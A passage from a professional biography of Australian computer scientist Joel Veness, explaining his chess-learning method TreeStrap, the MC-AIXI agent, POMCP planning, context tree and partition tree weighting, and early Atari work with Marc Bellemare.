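# Joel Veness: a professional biography

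## Early career at UNSW and the chess program that taught itself

Joel Veness is an Australian computer scientist who works on game-playing programs, reinforcement learning, data compression and sequence models (models, such as language models, that learn to predict the next element of a sequence). He wrote an undergraduate thesis in 2006 and received his doctorate from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney in 2011. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher under Michael Bowling at the University of Alberta in Canada before joining DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in the UK, as a research scientist. This outline comes from the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Joel Veness*, which cites his own website. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, also titled *Joel Veness*, lists publications from a 2007 conference paper to work from 2025.

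### Ideas behind the work

Much of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives while interacting with an environment. In a board game, the reward is the result, which comes only at the end, so the program needs a way to judge earlier positions. An evaluation function is a formula that scores a position without searching further ahead. A crude one for chess adds up the values of the pieces. Alan Blair's UNSW lecture slides, *Learning Games* (2018), give typical values of 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a knight or bishop, and 1 for a pawn.

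A chess program combines such a formula with a search. In minimax search, the program tries out its own moves and the opponent's replies to some depth, scores the positions where it stops, and works backward from those scores to choose a move, assuming each side picks what is best for itself. Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures, running more simulations of the promising ones, and can use the average outcomes in place of an evaluation function.

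In chess, a program can work out from the rules what each move leads to. In most other environments, an agent has to learn to predict the results of its actions, and Veness's work after chess relies heavily on one kind of predictor, the Bayesian mixture. It averages the predictions of many models, each weighted by its prior probability and by how well it has predicted so far. For example, a mixture might combine two models of a stream of bits with equal prior weight, where one model always predicts a 1 with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. The mixture first predicts a 1 with probability 1/2. If the first bit is a 1, the weights shift to 3/4 and 1/4, and the probability of another 1 rises to 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8.

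The usual score for such predictions is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The loss is one bit for an event given probability 1/2, two bits for one given probability 1/4, and zero for a certainty. These are literal bits, because a technique called arithmetic coding can use a predictor's probabilities to compress the data into a file whose length is within about two bits of the total log loss. A good predictor is therefore also a good compressor. A mixture of models gives any sequence at least *w* times the probability that a model with prior weight *w* gives it, so the mixture's total loss exceeds that model's by at most −log₂ *w* bits, however long the sequence grows. With the two models above, the mixture's total loss is at most one bit more than that of the better model.

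### Games of chance, and Bodo

Veness began with search in games with dice. The Chessprogramming wiki lists his 2006 thesis, *Expectimax Enhancements for Stochastic Game Players*, as a BSc thesis. Expectimax extends minimax to such games by averaging the values of the possible outcomes of each roll, weighted by their probabilities. This averaging makes it harder to skip parts of the search. A chess program can dismiss a move after finding one good reply, but at a dice roll, a program has to show that the weighted sum over all outcomes falls outside the range that could affect its choice of move.

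Bruce Ballard had worked out how to do this in 1983, by assuming the best or the worst about outcomes not yet searched. Suppose a roll has three equally likely outcomes, every score lies between −1 and +1, and the program needs the exact average only if it is no higher than 0.1. The first outcome is worth 0.8. If the second is worth more than 0.5, even a −1 for the third leaves the average above (0.8 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 0.1, so the program can skip the third. Ballard's Star1 algorithm works this way, and Star2 adds a preliminary search of one move after each outcome, which gives useful bounds early.

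In *Effective Use of Transposition Tables in Stochastic Game Tree Search*, Veness and Blair (2007) adapted a standard tool of chess programs, the transposition table, for use at points of chance such as dice rolls. A transposition table is a cache of positions the program has already searched. It saves work because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. An ordinary table keeps one score per position, with a flag for whether it is exact or only a bound. A search that breaks off at a dice roll may produce both an upper and a lower bound, so Veness and Blair stored both. They also had the program look up every outcome of a roll in the table before searching any of them.

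They tested the result on Dice, a game in which players place checkers on a 5 × 5 grid, a die decides the row or column, and four in a line wins. Over 50 test positions at a depth of 13, the new version of Star2 searched an average of 3.85 million positions, 37% fewer than the plain version's 6.12 million, and took 31% less time. Unpruned expectimax needed 37.8 million. Dice is especially favorable to the method because many orders of play lead to the same board. Veness and Blair called it a "prime candidate" for that reason and recommended the technique for games that share the property.

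Over the same years Veness wrote a chess engine, Bodo, in C, then rewrote it in C++ in 2005. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Bodo*, it was a conventional program with an alpha-beta search and a handwritten evaluation function that emphasized attacking the king and keeping the pieces active. Bodo played every year from 2003 to 2006 in the Australasian National Computer Chess Championship, part of a chess festival at the Australian National University. A program called Warp won the 2003 championship, which the Australian Chess Federation (2018) describes as an online event held on July 22. Bodo won in 2005 in a field of twelve, according to the list of champions in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Australasian National Computer Chess Championship*.

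In 2005 Bodo beat KnightCap, which won the event in 2001 and 2006. Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver had written KnightCap and let it tune its own evaluation function by playing. In his best-known chess work, Veness tried to do the same with less human help.

### Learning from the whole search tree

*Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* described the method at the 2009 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), where the organisers chose it for an oral presentation. Veness wrote the paper with Blair, David Silver of the University of Alberta, and William Uther of UNSW and the research centre NICTA.

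The starting point is temporal-difference (TD) learning. The evaluation function is a weighted sum, *H*(*s*) = *θ*₁*φ*₁(*s*) + *θ*₂*φ*₂(*s*) + …, where each *φ* is a feature of the position *s*, such as the presence of a knight on a certain square, and each *θ* is a weight that the program has to learn. Suppose the current position scores +1 and the position one time step later scores +3. TD learning assumes the later score is more accurate because it is closer to the end of the game. It multiplies the difference, +2, by a small step size *η* and by each feature's value in the earlier position, then adds the result to that feature's weight. The earlier position would now score slightly more than +1. Over many games, the final results come to influence the scores of earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening.

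This worked very well for backgammon. In chess it works badly without search, because a single tactical move can invalidate any static evaluation, and the later score is about as unreliable as the earlier one. A program that cannot look ahead also seldom finds a checkmate, so most of its practice games end in draws and it learns little from them.

Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program improved the target by moving the score of a position towards the result of a search from the position one turn later. KnightCap's method, TD-Leaf, instead adjusts the score of the position at the end of the expected best line towards the result of the next turn's search. Both methods need a real move and a real reply, so the target is only as good as the players. If the opponent blunders, the score jumps for a reason unrelated to the earlier position. Baxter and colleagues had to throw out such examples. They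 also started KnightCap with human values for the pieces and trained it against people of about its own strength. When it started from zero or random weights, it never got beyond weak amateur play.

Veness and colleagues instead had the program search from the current position *s* to obtain a value *V*(*s*), then move *H*(*s*), the score it gives the position without searching, towards that value. The update doesn't depend on the opponent's next move. The appeal is that if an evaluation function could reproduce the result of a search to depth *D*, a search to depth *k* with the new function would be worth a search to depth *k* + *D* with the old one. They called this version RootStrap because it corrects the score only at the root of the search tree.

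TreeStrap, the main proposal, corrects the program's evaluation of every position inside the search tree. After each search, it adds up *η*(*V*(*s*) − *H*(*s*))*φ*(*s*) over all these positions and changes the weights by the total. This uses many of the values a search produces, whereas the older methods used only one. It also trains the program on positions that hardly ever occur in real games. Most positions in a search tree are of this kind, because they come from moves that no sensible player would make. The program still has to score them properly, because a single absurd score can travel up the tree and decide the move.

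Alpha-beta search complicates this a little. It is much faster than minimax because it stops examining a position once that position cannot affect the result, but this leaves it with only a bound on the position's value. TreeStrap therefore corrects the evaluation function only when its score violates the bound. If the search shows that a position is worth at most 2 and the function scores it 5, TreeStrap lowers the score towards 2. If the function scores it 1, TreeStrap leaves the score unchanged because it is consistent with the bound.

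### Training and testing Meep

For the experiments, Veness and colleagues replaced Bodo's handwritten evaluation function with a weighted sum of 1,812 features, about 100 of which are active in a typical position. They called the modified program Meep. The features described material, the squares pieces stand on, pawn structure, mobility and king safety, and every weight began as a small random number. A win counted 9,999, a loss −9,999 and a draw 0. Because the weights were random, these results were at first the only meaningful scores in the search tree, and Meep had to learn everything else from them.

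Meep then played itself, with one minute per side and an extra second for every move, so a game took about five minutes. A small book of openings kept the games varied. Time spent updating the weights counted against each player's thinking time, so the methods were compared at equal computation. Afterwards, versions of Meep that used the same search and differed only in their weights played a tournament of roughly 16,000 games. The results are given as Elo ratings, where a lead of 300 to 500 points means that the stronger player wins about 85% to 95% of the time. The untrained player's rating was arbitrarily set at 250.

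| Training method | Scores corrected after each search | Best rating (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | none | 250 ± 63 |
| TD-Leaf | one, towards the next turn's search | 1068 ± 36 |
| RootStrap with alpha-beta | one, towards the current search | 1362 ± 59 |
| TreeStrap with minimax | all in the tree, towards exact values | 1807 ± 32 |
| TreeStrap with alpha-beta | all in the tree, towards values or bounds | 2157 ± 31 |

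TreeStrap with alpha-beta scored 795 rating points higher than RootStrap. This is the cleanest comparison because the two methods differ mainly in how many positions they correct. TreeStrap also scored 350 points higher with alpha-beta than with minimax, so the benefit of searching deeper outweighed the loss of exact values. A thousand training games, which would take about three and a half days if played one after another, were enough to learn good weights. The error margins reflect the number of tournament games but not chance differences between training runs. The published learning curves follow only one run per method, though gaps this large are unlikely to come from luck alone.

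These ratings cannot be compared with those of human players. To get a comparable rating, Veness and colleagues had Meep play about 1,000 games on the Internet Chess Club, mostly against people, at three minutes plus three seconds a move. With its self-taught weights, Meep's rating ranged from 1950 to 2197, which they described as weak master level. With a second set of weights, learned by playing the commercial program Shredder, Meep was about 150 points stronger, and its rating ranged from 2154 to 2338 over a similar number of games. Against International Masters, who rank one title below grandmaster, Meep scored 13.5 points out of 15.

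"Master level" therefore means master level at blitz chess on one website, where a computer's speed and steadiness help it more than they would in a game of several hours. Shredder already played at grandmaster strength, and KnightCap had reached master level with TD-Leaf, although it was given human piece values and played human opponents. Meep's advance was to reach master level from random weights by playing only against itself. The TD-Leaf version of Meep stayed at weak amateur level under the same conditions, which is good evidence that the method made the difference.

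People wrote Meep's search and chose its 1,812 features, all taken from Bodo. Meep taught itself only how much weight to give each feature, such as those for pawn structure. Veness and colleagues did not report whether the learned weights played better than Bodo's handwritten ones. They compared the two only for speed, and the learned function was about three times slower.

Chess programmers discussed the paper in January 2010 in a TalkChess thread titled *A paper about parameter tuning*. One called it the most interesting research on self-learning evaluation so far, but added that nobody knew whether it would carry over to anything besides "a stripped down bodo". When a TalkChess reader wanted to download Meep, Adam Hair replied that Veness had never released it. In *Temporal difference search*, Silver (2012) counted the paper's method, TreeStrap, among the successes of reinforcement learning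 in classic games. Blair was still teaching it at UNSW in 2018, covering it after Samuel's method and TD-Leaf. Veness returned to chess in 2024 as a co-author of a study of chess-playing transformers.

The work on Meep became the second half of Veness's doctoral thesis, *Approximate Universal Artificial Intelligence and Self-Play Learning for Games*. The Chessprogramming wiki lists five supervisors: Blair and Uther from the chess paper, plus Kee Siong Ng, Marcus Hutter and John Lloyd. The first half of the thesis is independent of the second and concerns AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent. VideoLectures' *Joel Veness* listed this subject, not chess, as his research when the site posted the recording of the 2009 talk.

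## Doctoral work: a computable approximation of AIXI

No computer can run AIXI, but Veness built an agent that follows the same plan and runs on a workstation. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), presented at the AAAI conference, described a first version. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) then gave the full account, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2011.

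Most of the group worked in Australia. Veness was at UNSW and NICTA, and Hutter was at the Australian National University (ANU) and NICTA. Kee Siong Ng listed Medicare Australia and ANU on the first paper and only ANU on the second. David Silver's affiliation changed from University College London to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. William Uther, of NICTA and UNSW, co-wrote only the journal paper.

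### The ideal agent

AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action *a* and receives a percept *x*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, started from the fact that decision theory already solves the problem of how to act when the agent knows the true probabilities of its environment. AIXI does not know them, so it uses a Bayesian mixture over every environment that a computer program could produce. At time *t*, looking *m* steps ahead, it takes the action *aₜ* that achieves the maximum in

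max(*aₜ*) Σ(*xₜ*) … max(*aₜ₊ₘ*) Σ(*xₜ₊ₘ*) (*rₜ* + … + *rₜ₊ₘ*) · *w*

where max(*a*) picks the best of all possible actions and Σ(*x*) adds up over all possible percepts. This is expectimax, the search that Veness had studied for dice games as an undergraduate, with an unknown environment in place of the dice.

The weight *w* measures how plausible a whole sequence of percepts is, given the actions. The sequence includes both the percepts AIXI has already received and the future ones it is considering. To find *w*, AIXI takes every program *q* that would output exactly this sequence in response to the actions, and adds up 2^−*ℓ*(*q*), where *ℓ*(*q*) is the program's length in bits. Simpler explanations therefore count for more. A program that is ten bits longer than another contributes 1/1,024 as much to the sum. AIXI needs no separate rule for learning, because any program that contradicts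 a past percept drops out of the sum.

If the shortest description of the true environment is *K* bits long, the expected squared errors of the mixture's predictions add up to at most 0.69*K*, however many cycles pass and whatever the agent does. The errors must therefore approach zero over time.

Computing *w* exactly is impossible because there are infinitely many programs, some run forever, and no general procedure can tell which ones will. More computing time improves the estimate, but the agent never learns how close it has come. Hutter also defined a computable variant, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but there are still far too many of those to try. Expectimax also requires too much computation. With 4 actions and 65,536 possible observations, as in the largest test below, looking four steps ahead means considering about 5 × 10²¹ sequences,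 before counting the different rewards.

### Learning with context trees

The new agent, MC-AIXI, replaces both the mixture and the search. For the mixture, Veness and colleagues used context tree weighting, a method for predicting bits that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995. Its basic component is the KT estimator, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the estimator gives a probability of (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1) that the next bit is one. With no data, that is 1/2. After three ones and one zero, it is (3 + 1/2)/(1 + 3 + 1) = 3.5/5 = 0.7, slightly less than the observed frequency of 3/4. Because of the added halves, the estimator never gives a bit a probability of zero, which would mean an infinite log loss if that bit occurred.

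A single KT estimator ignores the order of the bits. A prediction suffix tree has separate estimators for different contexts, which are sequences of recent bits. For example, a tree might use one estimator when the last bit was a 1, and one of two others when it was a 0, depending on the bit before it. Nobody knows in advance which tree suits an environment, so context tree weighting averages over all trees up to some maximum depth *D*. A tree that takes *n* bits to describe has prior probability 2^−*n*. With *D* = 3, the tree in the example takes five bits, so its prior probability is 1/32.

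A maximum depth of 1 allows only two trees, each with prior probability 1/2. One has a single estimator, and the other has separate estimators for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. Suppose that after an initial 0, which serves only as context, the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0. The single estimator gives these four bits probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/128. In the other tree, one estimator receives only ones and the other only zeros. Each gives its two bits probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so the tree gives all four bits probability 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64. This is six times as high, so the weights shift to 1/7 and 6/7. The first tree now predicts a 1 with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 5/6, so the mixture gives it probability 1/7 × 1/2 + 6/7 × 5/6 = 11/14, or about 0.79.

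The number of trees grows explosively, from 5 at depth 2 to 458,330 at depth 5, and MC-AIXI used depths of 32 to 96. Context tree weighting still computes the exact average, because the trees have most of their parts in common. It keeps one large tree with a node for every context, and calculates for each node

*P* = ½ *P*(KT) + ½ *P*₀*P*₁

where *P*(KT) is the probability that a KT estimator gives to all the bits seen in that context, and *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the values for the two contexts that look one bit further back. At the deepest nodes, *P* is simply *P*(KT). The value at the root is the probability under the whole mixture. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from the root, so the work grows in proportion to *D*, not to the number of trees.

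Veness and colleagues adapted the method for an agent in two ways. They encoded actions, observations and rewards as bits, but used the actions only as context, since the agent chooses them and does not need to predict them. In the journal version, they also gave each bit of the percept its own context tree, so that the agent would not confuse, for example, the first bit of a reward with the third bit of an observation. This agent performed as well as the earlier single-tree agent, and in some cases slightly better.

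### Planning by simulation

In place of exhaustive expectimax, MC-AIXI uses a Monte Carlo tree search called ρUCT. It extends UCT, an algorithm that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, to work with a learned model that depends on the whole history. Each simulation starts from the present and draws imaginary percepts from the context trees' predictions. At each point in the search tree, once it has tried every action, it picks the one with the highest

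*V*/(*m*(*β* − *α*)) + *C*√(log *T* / *Tₐ*)

*V* is the average total reward after that action in earlier simulations, *m* is the number of steps left, and *α* and *β* are the smallest and largest possible rewards. *T* counts the visits to this point, *Tₐ* counts those that took the action, and *C* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favors actions that have done well, and the second favors actions the search has rarely tried. Beyond the edge of the tree, the simulation continues with random actions. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the exact expectimax values for the model.

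The context trees keep learning during a simulation as though the simulated percepts were real, and the program undoes these updates afterwards. The search can therefore take into account the value of gaining information. In principle, an agent that plans this way explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring. But MC-AIXI could only search 2 to 12 cycles ahead, which is often too short for new information to lead to more reward. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take random actions as well, frequently at first and less often over time.

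### Tests on small problems

MC-AIXI learned eight small problems without being told the rules. In one of them, Tiger, gold lies behind one door and a tiger behind the other. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens, which reveals the tiger's position with 85% reliability. It earns 10 points for opening the door to the gold and loses 100 for opening the door to the tiger. Extended Tiger adds a chair, and the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up. In Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with three cards, the agent played against an opponent with an optimal strategy.

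After a learning phase with random exploration, Veness and colleagues turned exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table gives the resources MC-AIXI needed to get close to the best possible score. The last column gives the result for the same learned model with a simpler planner, which averages random simulations for each possible first action without building a search tree.

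| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Reward per cycle | Reward without search tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
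| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The search tree made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen, stand up and open a door in the right order. It also helped in rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to keep playing scissors and, after each loss to rock, answer the repeated rock with paper. MC-AIXI matched this strategy's average score of 0.25 per round. In most of the other problems the simpler planner did about as well, and Veness and colleagues concluded that their tests depended more on learning a good model than on planning several steps ahead.

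Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI with two other general agents. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum introduced in 1996, divides the agent's history into states, adding a distinction when a statistical test suggests it helps predict reward. Active-LZ predicts with a scheme based on Lempel-Ziv data compression. MC-AIXI matched or beat both agents on every problem they could run on. Active-LZ learned much more slowly than MC-AIXI. Veness and colleagues reported that its published results in rock-paper-scissors were still below the optimum after 100 million cycles, while the first version of MC-AIXI reached the optimum within a million. Active-LZ could not play tic-tac-toe in reasonable time because it has to go through every possible percept in each cycle.

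The comparison with U-Tree is less conclusive. No public version existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own and had to settle many details themselves. It ran so slowly that they limited it to 50,000 cycles per problem. They also used the same MC-AIXI algorithm on every problem but chose its context depth, planning horizon and exploration rate separately for each. Unlike Meep's code, the code for all three agents was public.

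The hardest test was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent saw only part of the 17 × 17 maze. On each move it received 16 bits showing nearby walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of food within a few squares, and whether a power pill was active. It earned 10 points for eating a food pellet, lost 10 for hitting a wall and lost 50 for getting caught. MC-AIXI's score rose with experience and with more simulations per move. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. It sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the test shows steady improvement but not how close the agent came to playing well.

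### Planning with a known simulator

Silver and Veness also used Monte Carlo tree search on an easier version of the problem, in which the agent already has a simulator of the environment and only the current state is hidden. In Battleship, for example, a player knows the rules but not where the ships are. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The standard approach maintains a probability for every possible state, which is infeasible for Battleship on a 10 × 10 grid, with its roughly 10¹⁸ states.

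*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, which Silver and Veness presented at the 2010 NIPS conference, describes POMCP, a planner that represents the agent's beliefs by a sample of possible states, or particles. Each simulation picks one particle, treats it as the true state and plays forward from there. The search tree branches on actions and observations, since the agent will have only these to guide its choices. After each real move, POMCP simulates the same action from randomly chosen particles and keeps the resulting states when the simulated observation matches the real one. In the larger problems, it also adds altered copies of particles, for instance with two ships swapped, so that it does not run out of particles.

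One test was Rocksample, in which a robot must work out which rocks on a grid are valuable and sample them. On a version with 247,808 states, POMCP scored 20.0 with one second per move. SARSOP, the best earlier planner, scored 21.6 after about 1,000 seconds of preparation, and POMCP matched it when given four seconds per move. On a version with 7.4 million states, which the earlier planners could not handle, POMCP scored 15.3, about twice as much as simulations without a search tree. These runs included built-in advice about which rocks to prefer. In a Pacman game without such advice, POMCP scored 260, compared with 130 for simulations without a tree. The tree helped only a little in Battleship.

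These Pacman scores are not evidence about MC-AIXI, which played under different rules and had to learn them. Later work did apply the idea of sampling from the agent's beliefs to learning agents. MC-AIXI updates its context trees at every step of every simulation. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, Guez, Silver and Dayan avoided this kind of updating by drawing models from the agent's current beliefs, much as POMCP draws states.

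### How close MC-AIXI comes to AIXI

Veness and colleagues called MC-AIXI the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. They knew that Jan Poland and Hutter had studied AIXI's behavior in tiny repeated games, where brute force is enough, and that Sergey Pankov had proposed sampling programs at random to approximate the mixture. In the paper's conclusion, they made the narrower claim that MC-AIXI was the first feasible general agent to approximate AIXI "*directly* and *scalably*". That narrower claim has held up. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter still described MC-AIXI as the first tractable approximation in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023), though two of the three had worked on it.

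The formulas for AIXI and MC-AIXI look almost the same. Both combine expectimax with a mixture that favors simple models, but MC-AIXI's mixture contains only suffix trees of limited depth, which greatly restricts the patterns it can learn. For example, a short program can produce the binary digits of π, so AIXI would soon predict them almost perfectly, while a context tree would almost certainly do no better than guessing. MC-AIXI also has a short memory. In Pacman, each cycle takes up 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covers fewer than four moves, which may be why the agent got lost in long corridors.

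Veness and colleagues said that the agent would do badly in environments that such trees cannot predict, and would need an impractical amount of experience if the right tree was large. They thought it unrealistic to expect MC-AIXI to handle real images or sound. They listed its reliance on random exploration as the other main limitation.

Their mathematical guarantees depend on the same restriction. If the environment's behavior follows fixed probabilities that depend only on a limited number of recent cycles, and the trees are deep enough, the average squared prediction error falls towards zero at a rate of (log *n*)/*n* over *n* cycles. If the environment also never lets the agent make an irreversible mistake, the agent's average reward should approach the best possible, given enough simulations and a long enough horizon, though Veness and colleagues acknowledged that their argument for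 this was not fully rigorous.

Later researchers have mostly tried to enlarge the set of models. The journal paper had suggested that the trees could branch on any yes-or-no question about the history, not just on the most recent bits. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) built an agent of this kind in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, but its questions were still fixed at the start. Yang-Zhao and colleagues objected that if a fixed set lacks the right model, no amount of data can compensate, and designed an agent that can accept new models from a person while it runs. In *Approximating Solomonoff Induction*, a post on his blog, Ng called the context-tree predictors "reasonably effective" approximations of AIXI's predictor.

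However, good prediction may not be enough for good planning. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studied agents that plan with an approximation of an ideal mixture. Such an agent's actions determine which situations its model has to predict, and its planner tends to steer towards those where the predictions are too optimistic. A model can be accurate on the data it learned from and still give the planner wrong predictions about actions the agent has rarely tried. Suwandi's results concern learned approximations in general, not MC-AIXI's exact mixture over a smaller set of models. The danger for MC-AIXI is greatest when none of its trees fits the environment, because its guarantees then no longer apply.

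### The thesis and its supervisors

Veness wrote in his thesis that it had been an open question whether Hutter's theory had any relevance for people working on reinforcement learning. He concluded that it did, and that it deserved further research. The experiments support a modest version of this conclusion. Context tree weighting and UCT already existed, and the theory contributed a reason to combine them and a way to analyze the result. The combined agent learned a varied set of problems, nearly all of them small.

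The Chessprogramming wiki lists Ng, Hutter, Uther, Blair and Lloyd as Veness's supervisors. The first three co-authored the journal paper, and the other two are thanked in its acknowledgments. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only Hutter as an advisor. Veness continued to work with Hutter long after the doctorate. The two supervised Elliot Catt's doctoral research at ANU between 2018 and 2022, which led to a thesis on the same theory, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

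## Postdoctoral work in Alberta and the move to DeepMind

Veness finished his doctorate in 2011. By November of that year he was working under Michael Bowling at the University of Alberta, the affiliation he gave in Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), *Context Tree Switching*. In his main papers from the next two years, he continued two lines of work from his thesis, improving the kind of predictor that MC-AIXI relied on and looking for better tests of general agents. He also returned to search in games, in two papers with Marc Lanctot that dblp lists under 2011 and 2013.

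### Switching between context trees

Context tree weighting loses little compared with the best single suffix tree, but the best tree may change as data comes in. A small tree has few probabilities to learn, so it often predicts better at first, until a larger one overtakes it.

Veness and colleagues therefore averaged over sequences of trees. At each node, the new method still mixes two options, stopping there and looking one bit further back. After *n* bits, it also moves a fraction 1/*n* of each option's current weight to the other, so an option that starts badly can recover quickly. The computation per bit still grows only in proportion to the depth of the trees. Compared with a fixed tree of depth *d*, the method adds at most (*d* + 1) log₂ *n* bits of loss, or about 220 bits for a tree of depth 10 and a million bits of data.

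On the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of files for testing compression, switching produced files up to 7% smaller than plain context tree weighting did, but it was slightly worse on four of the 18 files. With further refinements and a longer context, it averaged 1.93 bits per byte of the original, compared with 1.99 for the best available context tree weighting program and 1.89 for the strongest compressor tested.

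One refinement multiplied the counts in each KT estimator by 0.98 at every update, so old data gradually lost influence. This can help because a KT estimator assumes the probability of a one never changes.

### Partition tree weighting

*Partition Tree Weighting* (2012) presented a more principled way to handle change. Veness wrote it with Martha White, Bowling and András György, all at Alberta.

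The sequence 0011 shows the idea. A single KT estimator gives it probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/6 × 3/8 = 3/128, a log loss of 5.4 bits. Nearly half of that loss comes from the first 1, which had a probability of only 1/6 after two zeros. Starting a new estimator halfway through gives each half probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 and the whole sequence 9/64, a loss of 2.8 bits. An equal mixture of the two options, which doesn't require knowing in advance whether a change is coming, gives 21/256, or 3.6 bits. That is 0.8 bits more than with knowledge of the change and 1.8 bits less than with the single estimator.

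Partition tree weighting makes this choice repeatedly. It mixes treating a stretch of data as one segment with cutting it in half, and does the same for each half, down to single bits. This allows five partitions of four bits, with a prior weight of 1/2 on the undivided one and 1/8 on each of the others. The full method gives 0011 probability 31/512, or 4.0 bits. This is slightly worse than the mixture of two options because the full method also puts weight on cuts that are unnecessary for this sequence.

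The number of partitions grows as explosively as the number of context trees, but the method can still compute the exact average over all of them. It calculates for each stretch

*P* = ½ *P*(base) + ½ *P*(left) *P*(right)

where *P*(base) is the probability that one estimator gives to the whole stretch, and *P*(left) and *P*(right) are the values for its two halves. Context tree weighting uses the same formula, but divides the data by the bits that came before, not by time. Dividing by time saves memory, because once a segment has ended, the algorithm can fold it into a single number. For a million bits it has to keep only about 20 levels of the tree. The base predictor does not have to be a KT estimator, so the method can adapt almost any predictor to a changing source.

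The drawback is that the method can cut the sequence only at halves, quarters, eighths and so on. A change exactly halfway through 1,024 bits requires two segments. A change after the first bit requires 11, with lengths 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the estimator starts from scratch in each. Veness and colleagues proved that for *n* bits, the method needs at most log₂ *n* + 1 segments (with the logarithm rounded up) for each real segment. With KT estimators, the extra loss grows at most in proportion to the number of real segments times (log *n*)². An older method by Frans Willems averages over every possible partition, but its running time grows with the square of the length.

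On artificial data, partition tree weighting did best when changes were rare. When changes were very frequent, a method that György had developed with others did slightly better but took five times as long. Veness and colleagues also replaced the plain KT estimator inside context tree switching with partition tree weighting and compressed the Calgary files again. A file of geophysical data shrank from 4.38 to 4.20 bits per byte, while the results for English text hardly changed. They wrote that their method consistently matched or beat the alternatives, which is nearly right, although simply shrinking old counts did better by 0.01 bits per byte on two files.

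### From prediction to bandits

More than a decade later, *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Veness, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to choosing actions. In a bandit problem, a player chooses among options, called arms, that pay out with unknown probabilities, like a row of slot machines. In this version the probabilities change abruptly at unknown times, and the player learns only about the arm it pulls.

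Their algorithm, ActivePTW, first randomly selects one of the segments that contain the present moment, using the probabilities the mixture assigns to them. The chosen segment determines how much past data it uses. It then draws a plausible payout probability for each arm, based on the results in that segment, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. When the payout probabilities don't change, it behaves almost exactly like Thompson sampling, a standard method that always uses all the data.

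In a test with two arms and a million pulls, where the payout rates changed every 1,000 pulls on average, ActivePTW earned about 1,625 fewer payouts than a player who always knew the best arm. Thompson sampling earned about 14,689 fewer. The best competing method, which uses only a window of recent pulls, earned 3,557 fewer, even though Veness and colleagues had set its window to the average time between changes. With many arms and frequent changes, ActivePTW did worse than UCB, a simple method that gives rarely tried arms a bonus.

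ActivePTW can also miss a change that does not affect the arm it is pulling. In one test with ten arms, the initially best arm's reward rate stayed at 20% while another's rose from 10% to 80%, and ActivePTW did about as badly as Thompson sampling. A version that sometimes pulls a random arm did better in this test but worse than the original when nothing changed. Veness and colleagues proved a limit on the algorithm's prediction loss but left a guarantee about its rewards to future work.

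### Work with Marc Bellemare

In Alberta, Veness worked closely with a doctoral student, Marc Bellemare. In his thesis, *Fast, Scalable Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensional Domains* (Gendron-Bellemare, 2013), Bellemare thanked Richard Sutton for getting him started, Bowling for guiding him to the end, and Veness for taking the time "to show me the finer details of research" and for constantly butting heads with him. He did not call Veness a supervisor, so Veness was probably an informal mentor.

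It was a substantial part all the same. The thesis makes three main contributions, and Bellemare, Veness and Bowling published a joint paper on each in 2012 or 2013. All three deal with the large screen images of the Atari 2600, a home video game console from the 1970s:

- Contingency awareness means learning which parts of the screen the player controls. Bellemare used this to produce better features for learning.
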